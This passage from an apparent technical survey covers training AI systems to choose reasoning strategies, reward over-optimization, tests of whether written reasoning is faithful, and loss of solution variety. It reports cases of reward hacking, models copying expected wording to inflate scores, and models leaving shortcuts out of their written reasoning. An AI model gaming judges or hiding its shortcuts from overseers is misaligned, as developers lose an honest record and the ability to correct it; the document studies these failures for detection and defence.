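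*Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called CRAFT on questions that require facts from several documents. The model writes a plan, lists the documents it will use, reasons and then answers. A program checks the format, the list and the answer. A language-model judge checks whether the reasoning follows the plan, uses only the listed documents and supports the answer, and whether the documents back up its claims.

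On MuSiQue, the hardest of three tests, CRAFT raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 35.8% to 53.1%. The share of responses that the judge found consistent overall rose from 58.5% to 83.9%. Both measures also improved on the other two tests. Judging the reasoning doesn't have to reduce accuracy, but the model was also rewarded for right answers and correct lists of documents, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the judge. Liu and colleagues describe the accuracy gains from this kind of training as usually modest.

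CRAFT also uses "faithful" in a limited sense. Its judge checks that the reasoning is consistent and supported by the documents, but it can't check how the model found the answer. A model that guessed the answer and then wrote a well-supported justification could pass all four checks.

The case against judging reasoning is that developers lose an honest record of what the model is doing. When a model's reasoning describes a shortcut, developers can see which task or checker to repair. The record also helps them choose strategies, because they often identify the strategy a model used by reading its reasoning. If a model learns to describe every solution as careful algebra, the scores for algebra will include episodes in which it used another method.

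Google's result is the most direct evidence for this concern. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a related case without any change to the model's weights. A new prompt raised the model's score for matching the expected explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model had copied the expected wording and was no better at finding defects. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write while reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at this, which nobody knew at its release because the test did not yet exist.

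Leaving reasoning alone doesn't guarantee honesty either. At the start of Google's run, 11.2% of shortcuts weren't mentioned in the written reasoning. Anthropic treats reasoning transcripts cautiously for this reason. When its researchers study why a model misbehaved, they also look at the alternatives it had and at how its behaviour changed in similar runs.

Google says it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. DeepSeek left learned reward models out of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training to prevent the model from exploiting them, not to keep its written reasoning honest.

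The evidence on the two sides comes from different kinds of judging. Google penalised the model for mentioning a shortcut, whereas CRAFT rewards claims that someone can check against a document. Penalising admissions seems much more dangerous, since the easiest way to avoid the penalty is to stop admitting shortcuts. Rewarding supported claims is probably safer, but CRAFT's tests measured accuracy and consistency, not whether the model became less open about its shortcuts.

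### Judging only part of the record

One compromise is to judge only the answer, as Thought Preference Optimization does. This gives up the benefits of checking steps, and it may not fully protect the reasoning. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so habits learned in one could spread to the other.

Another option is to judge only a declared plan, as SURE does. The model states its intended strategy in the plan, so this fits the aim of improving the choice of strategy. But the model may write an attractive plan and then ignore it. CRAFT's first check, whether the reasoning follows the plan, could catch this, but then a judge has to read the reasoning again. A developer could run the check on a sample of episodes and use the results only to measure the problem, keeping them out of the reward. A stronger test would be to give the model a different plan and see whether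 its work changes.

How much a system can learn to exploit the judge depends partly on the policy adapter. If judges compare full episodes but the scores only change a table of weights or a selector, the model that writes the reasoning never learns from the verdicts. A biased judge can still make the system choose strategy C too often. DPO or reinforcement learning on whole episodes also trains the model that writes the reasoning, so it can learn new ways to impress the judge. A developer who wants judges to read the reasoning but also wants it to remain an honest record has a good reason to start with a table or selector.

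### What the remedies achieve

The KL penalty is the standard protection, but Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping training early. At a given distance from the original policy, the penalty left true quality unchanged but raised the reward model's score, which widened the gap between apparent and true quality. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. In *Better Call Reward*, the recorded KL distance was only 0.007 when a third of the right answers at step 15 had already been lost. Training software often records an average per token, so this number may not be comparable with Gao and colleagues' figures, but it shows that a small KL value doesn't guarantee safety.

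Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy should move for a given amount of data. They found that the largest possible gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln M and K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL distance. Increasing M from 1,000 to 1,000,000 doubles ln M from 6.9 to 13.8. The permitted distance can then also double, but the possible gain rises by only about 41%. Beyond that point, moving further from the original policy mostly exploits the reward model's errors.

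They tested the dependence on M with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gains for their smallest reward model. A version with ln M instead of its square root explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The pattern also held when random noise changed about a third of the labels. But they only selected or reweighted stored answers, and did not train a policy or use human labels. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL distance than selecting answers, so a developer can't take a limit for training directly from this formula.

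A model has less to gain from pleasing the judge if the judge's score counts only when the answer is correct, as with the plan score in SURE. This works well against persuasive wrong answers, but the model can still exploit the judge when the choice is between correct ones. On open-ended tasks, a developer can instead require the judge to quote text for each criterion, as in the regrading in *OPD Before RL*, so that a claim that "this answer meets every requirement" earns no credit by itself.

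Using several reward models helps if they make different mistakes. If a trick fools each of three models 20% of the time, independently, it fools all three only 0.8% of the time. If all three learned from the same biased comparisons, a trick that fools one may almost always fool the others. Aouad and colleagues cite research by Eisenstein and others in which groups of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same family as the training judge detected the decline in medical answers but underestimated it, which is another reason to mix model families.

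Fresh comparisons let the reward model learn about the episodes that the current policy produces. The Pong agent described earlier shows what can go wrong without them. Gao and colleagues use their formula to estimate the benefit of dividing the same total distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each:

extra gain = β × d × ln k.

In the example with β = 1/3, four rounds would raise the gain at d = 7.4 from 2.46 to 5.88. That is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that every round starts again on the steep part of the curve and that each new reward model is as good as the last. The team did not test either assumption. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining with new human feedback slows over-optimization, but that the benefit shrinks with each round.

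Early stopping saves the version of the model from when true quality was highest. Finding that version requires a measure that training doesn't reward, because the training score will usually still be rising. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge and a stronger judge from another family grade the same answers to a separate set of questions every 20 steps. If one judge is always stricter, the gap between their scores stays constant. If the training judge's score rises while the other's falls, the model has probably started to exploit the training judge.

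The second judge can still make the same mistake as the first. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three models from different companies and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. But the panel uses the same rubric as the training judge, so it can't reveal important omissions in the rubric. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) gives two judges a reference answer instead of a rubric. Their scores rose along with the training score, which is better evidence of real improvement than a higher rubric score alone.

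How often a developer checks also matters. In the legal example, accuracy was already falling between steps 15 and 30, so a check every 100 steps would have come too late. But when a developer compares many checkpoints on a small set of questions, the best one may have scored highest by chance. At an accuracy of about 50%, the standard error is 5.5 percentage points with 84 questions and 2.5 points with 400. Testing the chosen checkpoint on a second set of questions can show whether it is really better.

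## Checking whether the choice of strategy has improved

An adapted system can solve more problems without choosing its strategies any better. It may instead have become better at arithmetic or learned to finish before the token limit. Running checks in stages, starting with the one that takes the fewest resources, helps distinguish these explanations.

| Stage | What to measure | What it can't show |
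|---|---|---|
| Scores | How often they predict the winner of a comparison | Whether training on them produces a better policy |
| Choices | How often the system picks the best strategy, and what it loses otherwise | Whether overall results have improved |
| Results | Success before and after adaptation | Why success changed |
| Side effects | Variety, cost and the honesty of the written reasoning | Harms that nobody thought to measure |

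Every stage needs problems that weren't used in training. Holding back some comparisons isn't enough, because the reward model may already have learned from other comparisons on the same problem which strategy wins.

### Checking the scores

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Before Acting*, trained a model to estimate how likely an agent is to complete its task after each possible next tool call. On held-out pairs, they checked whether the model picked the better call and how accurately it estimated the difference between the two calls' chances of success. On one dataset its average error was 0.21, compared with 0.48 for a version not trained directly on these differences. An error of 0.21 is still large when two strategies differ by only 0.1 or 0.2.

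A reward model that scores answers accurately doesn't necessarily train a good policy. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) measured how often 113 reward models picked the right answer from four, then had each model choose among 16 answers from a language model. Accuracy on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers, but it predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Of the 17 reward models tested in reinforcement learning, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good policies, and some of the top scorers helped little because they came from a different base model than the policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports a negative correlation between accuracy on this benchmark and the improvement from training.

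One likely reason is that picking from 16 answers leaves the model unchanged, so it can't learn to exploit the reward model. Using a table of weights or a selector also leaves the model unchanged, so accuracy is probably a better guide for those adapters, though none of these studies tested them.

The reasons behind a judge's verdicts may matter as well. A judge might correctly prefer the kinder of two replies, but do so because it used bullet points. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) used two language-model judges to train copies of the same model. The judges' accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks, yet the copy trained with the first judge improved, while the copy trained with the second collapsed even as its reward kept rising. On one benchmark, 59% of the second judge's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 40% of the first's.

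Across the paper's judges, plain accuracy correlated with policy quality at only 0.22–0.38, while the share of verdicts with both the right winner and a sound reason correlated at 0.92–0.96. The contrast depends heavily on the one collapse. Among the six judges for which the paper lists the policy's average score, the correlation is 0.65–0.81 for plain accuracy and 0.81–0.92 for the stricter measure. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote most of the reference reasons and decided whether the judges' reasons matched them.

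Once training starts, the scores need another check on episodes from the changing policy. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared rewards with an answer key on all 25,600 samples from a training run. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the true success rate for all 100 steps, so the rewards did not overstate the policy's success on average. Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so people would have to judge a sample of the new episodes instead.

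### The forced-strategy test

The next stage measures choice separately from execution:

1. Run every strategy several times on each new problem, using the adapted model. Check the logs to confirm that the model used the strategy it had instructions to use.
2. Use half of the runs to find the best strategy for each problem, and the other half to estimate success rates.
3. Let the system choose freely on the same problems, and record how often it picks each strategy.
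4. Calculate how often it picks the best strategy and how much success it loses by picking others.

If q(x, s) is the success rate of strategy s on problem x, and p(s | x) is the system's probability of choosing it, then

loss from choice = average over problems of [q(x, best) − Σ p(s | x) × q(x, s)].

Splitting the runs matters because the apparent winner is partly lucky. Suppose two strategies both succeed half the time on every problem, and an experimenter runs each eight times. The luckier one will appear to succeed about 60% of the time. A system that picks between them at random will then seem to do ten points worse than the best choice, although both strategies are equally good.

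The table shows strategies A (prose) and C (a program) on a test where half the problems have awkward numbers and half have confusing stories.

| | Before | Better execution only | Better execution and choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awkward numbers: success of A and C | 50% and 80% | 60% and 90% | 60% and 90% |
| Confusing stories: success of A and C | 70% and 40% | 80% and 50% | 80% and 50% |
| How often the system picks the better strategy | 50% | 50% | 80% |
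| Overall success | 60% | 70% | 79% |
| Success with perfect choice | 75% | 85% | 85% |
| Loss from choice | 15 points | 15 points | 6 points |

In the middle column, overall success has risen by ten points, but the system still chooses at random. A system that always used A, or always used C, would succeed 70% of the time, and the system does better than that only in the last column. Combining the new choices with the old success rates gives 69%, so 9 of the 19 points gained in the last column come from choice and 10 from execution.

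The loss is more informative than the pick rate, since picking the second-best strategy makes almost no difference when the top two are nearly equal. The pick rate is even less informative when the "best" strategy is chosen from a single run of each strategy, as in CU-DPO.

When the better strategy for each problem type is already known, checking can take less work. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used a simple program to label each attempt as forward or backward reasoning. They could then count failed attempts that used the wrong strategy separately from those that used the right one but contained a mistake.

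The test can also show how much room there is to improve. Li and colleagues found that at 49% of the decision points they examined, an agent ranked a tool above an alternative that had a higher success rate.

### Testing whether the system follows its plan

A system could declare strategy C but work in prose, and it would still pass a test that counts only declarations. To check whether the declared plan affects the work, an experimenter can replace it and let the model continue. Based on the forced-strategy results in the last column of the table, replacing a C plan with an A plan on a problem with awkward numbers should lower success from 90% to about 60%, and the trajectory should no longer contain a program. If neither changes, the plan had little influence on the work.

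Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowing What to Solve Before How*, tried to train models for this kind of consistency. They taught models to describe a problem's type, useful tools and likely pitfalls before planning a solution. A language-model critic then rewarded plans that followed from the description, regardless of the plans' quality. Such a critic can check that the description and plan agree, but not that either one affects the work, so an experimenter still has to swap plans to test that. It is best to swap two sound plans for the same problem, because a plan for a different problem could lead the model to solve the wrong one.

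### Does the written reasoning drive the answer?

Tests that edit the text can exaggerate how much a model relies on its written reasoning. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) tested two small Qwen models on chains of two to six made-up facts. When the researchers changed a step in the text, the 4-billion-parameter model gave the answer implied by the change in 88.2% of cases. They then left the text unchanged and replaced only the activations at that step with those from a run in which the step had a different result. This produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they replaced activations at a random position.

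The smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, relied less on its steps. Replacing activations changed its answer as predicted in 68% of cases on chains of two facts, but in only 30% on chains of six. Both models had to write out every step in a fixed format, so ordinary reasoning could give different results.

On an easy task, most of a model's written reasoning may be unnecessary. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that only about 14% of DeepSeek-V3.2's steps were necessary when it judged whether short texts were positive or negative. When asked to explain why each step mattered, the model wrote more steps, but the necessary share rose only to 15%.

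Several other experiments found reasoning and answers coming apart:

- In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. Their reasoning was still 96% as similar as when the answers matched. GPT-4o was the one clear exception.
- *RFEval* (2026) inserted flawed reasoning into models' work. In about 75% of the failures of one model, Magistral Small, the answer did not follow a change in the reasoning.
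- *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites earlier research in which models trained with reinforcement learning admitted relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

It is therefore safer to label the strategy by what the system did than by what it wrote. A log of calls to the code interpreter is good evidence that the system used strategy C, but the sentence "I will solve this carefully with algebra" is only weak evidence that it used algebra.

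Long agent runs also need more than one label, because the approach can change along the way. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared people and two AI agents on seven machine-learning competitions, counting an edit as a pivot if it changed something basic, such as the type of model or how it was tested. People pivoted in 25% of edits, the agent Codex in 9% and the agent MLEvolve in 58%. Pivoting more often doesn't mean choosing better, since people's scores tended to improve after a pivot, while MLEvolve's gains and losses cancelled out.

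A planning prompt based on human practice raised Codex's scores in some of the competitions. Of six working habits the team tracked, three moved towards the human level and three moved away. These changes are uncertain because only seven runs used the prompt, but they show why a better score doesn't prove that an agent has adopted the intended way of working.

### Measuring results on new problems

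The old and new systems should attempt the same problems under the same limits, and the choice of limits can change the result. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) compared DeepScaleR, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with the model it came from. DeepScaleR led by 19.1 points on first attempts with a limit of 8,000 tokens, but by only 7.6 points with 32,000. At the lower limit, the original model ran out of tokens in 31% of its attempts and DeepScaleR in 12%, so much of the apparent gain came from giving shorter answers.

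Small test sets can also be misleading. Wang and Zhang's method raised Qwen3-4B's score on the 2025 AIME from 60.00% to 63.33%, but the test has only 30 problems, so the model solved 19 instead of 18.

Even a much larger rise can be luck. Suppose that, on a 30-problem test, an adapted system solves six problems that the old one failed and fails two that the old one solved. Its score rises by 13.3 percentage points. If the adaptation had no effect and each of the eight changes was equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would still occur 29% of the time.

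Repeating each problem many times removes the random variation between runs but not the variation from which problems are in the test. If the true effect of adaptation varies between problems with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average effect over 30 problems has a standard error of 3.7 points, however many attempts the system makes. With 300 problems, it falls to 1.2 points. In Yang's simulations, which fixed the total at about a million attempts, using 4,000 problems with 128 attempts per model on each problem gave an 88% chance of detecting a real loss, compared with 49% for 1,000 problems with 512 attempts.

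### When variety disappears

Adaptation is meant to change how often a system uses each strategy, so some loss of variety is normal. The loss does harm if the system drops the only strategy that worked on certain problems, or if it makes several attempts and needs them to differ.

Researchers usually look for this harm with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a model solves one problem 60% of the time and another 10% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Average pass@1 rises from 35% to 45%, but average pass@32 falls from 98% to 50%.

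*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reported this pattern in many models. Models trained with verifiable rewards did better than the original models when given few attempts, but worse when given many. The paper concluded that training had made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones.

Later findings differ on how general the pattern is. Yang tested nine public models, including four from the 2025 paper, at limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens. Only one showed a statistically supported reversal, and only narrowly. On 1,060 new competition problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens, two models with 1.5 billion parameters showed the reversal. They led by 7.6 and 11.4 points on the first attempt but trailed by about 2 points within 128 attempts. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no statistically supported loss.

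The losses in Yang's tests came from about 2–3% of the problems, on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. One of the two trained models solved the first in 105 of its attempts and the second in none. An average over all the problems would not show these opposite changes.

Some kinds of training seem to avoid the loss. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used a teacher's guidance on problems near the limit of what a model could solve, and raised success both on the first attempt and within 256 attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that models trained with ordinary GRPO stopped solving problems that the original model had solved only rarely. Keeping the policy closer to the original model on those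 problems preserved the ability to solve them.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) argues that the loss is unavoidable under certain conditions. The proof covers a policy that uses one set of strategy weights for all problems, like the table of weights described earlier. If each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can, any change in the weights that raises average first-attempt success must lower success on at least one problem. But the proof assumes that each strategy's success rate stays fixed, so better execution can avoid the loss. A selector that sets the weights separately for each problem can also avoid it.

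Some reported reversals aren't good evidence for either side. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its result "decisive" after success within 64 attempts fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Solving one fewer problem out of 30, 19 instead of 20, would produce that drop.

Together, the experiments suggest that training on right answers alone can make a model, especially a small one, lose some of its rare solutions, but that this doesn't always happen.

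Pass@k can also miss a loss of strategies, because it measures only whether any attempt succeeded. Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026), in *EliteReplay*, counted distinct correct strategies by comparing the structure of the database queries a model wrote. Two training methods solved almost the same share of questions within 128 attempts (73.7% and 74.8%), but one produced 6.2 correct strategies per question and the other 9.1. GRPO and three related methods kept only 30–39% of the original model's correct strategies. The paper's own method, which also trained on a stored collection of varied solutions, kept about 60%.

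These percentages should be compared with a baseline, since even an unchanged model would not repeat every rare strategy. A strategy that appears in 1 of 128 attempts on average has only a 63% chance of appearing in a new batch of 128. The practical drawback was clearer on questions with two valid readings. The original model covered both readings on 37.0% of them, the model trained with the team's method on 27.0%, and the best of the other trained models on 14.2%.

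For free-form mathematics, a language model can group the solutions by method, as in *DyJR* (2026), though it may make mistakes. The first count should come early. In an experiment on models that work with images and text, *All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026) found that variety dropped sharply within the first 20 training steps.

### When to stop or reverse an adaptation

A developer should set limits for these measures before release and keep the old policy running on a small share of requests for comparison. Any of the following is a reason to pause the adaptation or return to the old policy:

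- The training score keeps rising while an independent measure of quality falls.
- The average reward is higher than the success rate that people or a checker find in the system's own recent episodes.
- The loss from choice on recent problems is larger than it was before adaptation.
- A strategy has almost disappeared, although it is the only one that works on some problems.
- The system gives the same wrong answer in every attempt on a growing number of problems.
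- Replacing the declared plan no longer changes the work.
- Cost, waiting time or the share of unfinished episodes rises without a matching gain in success.
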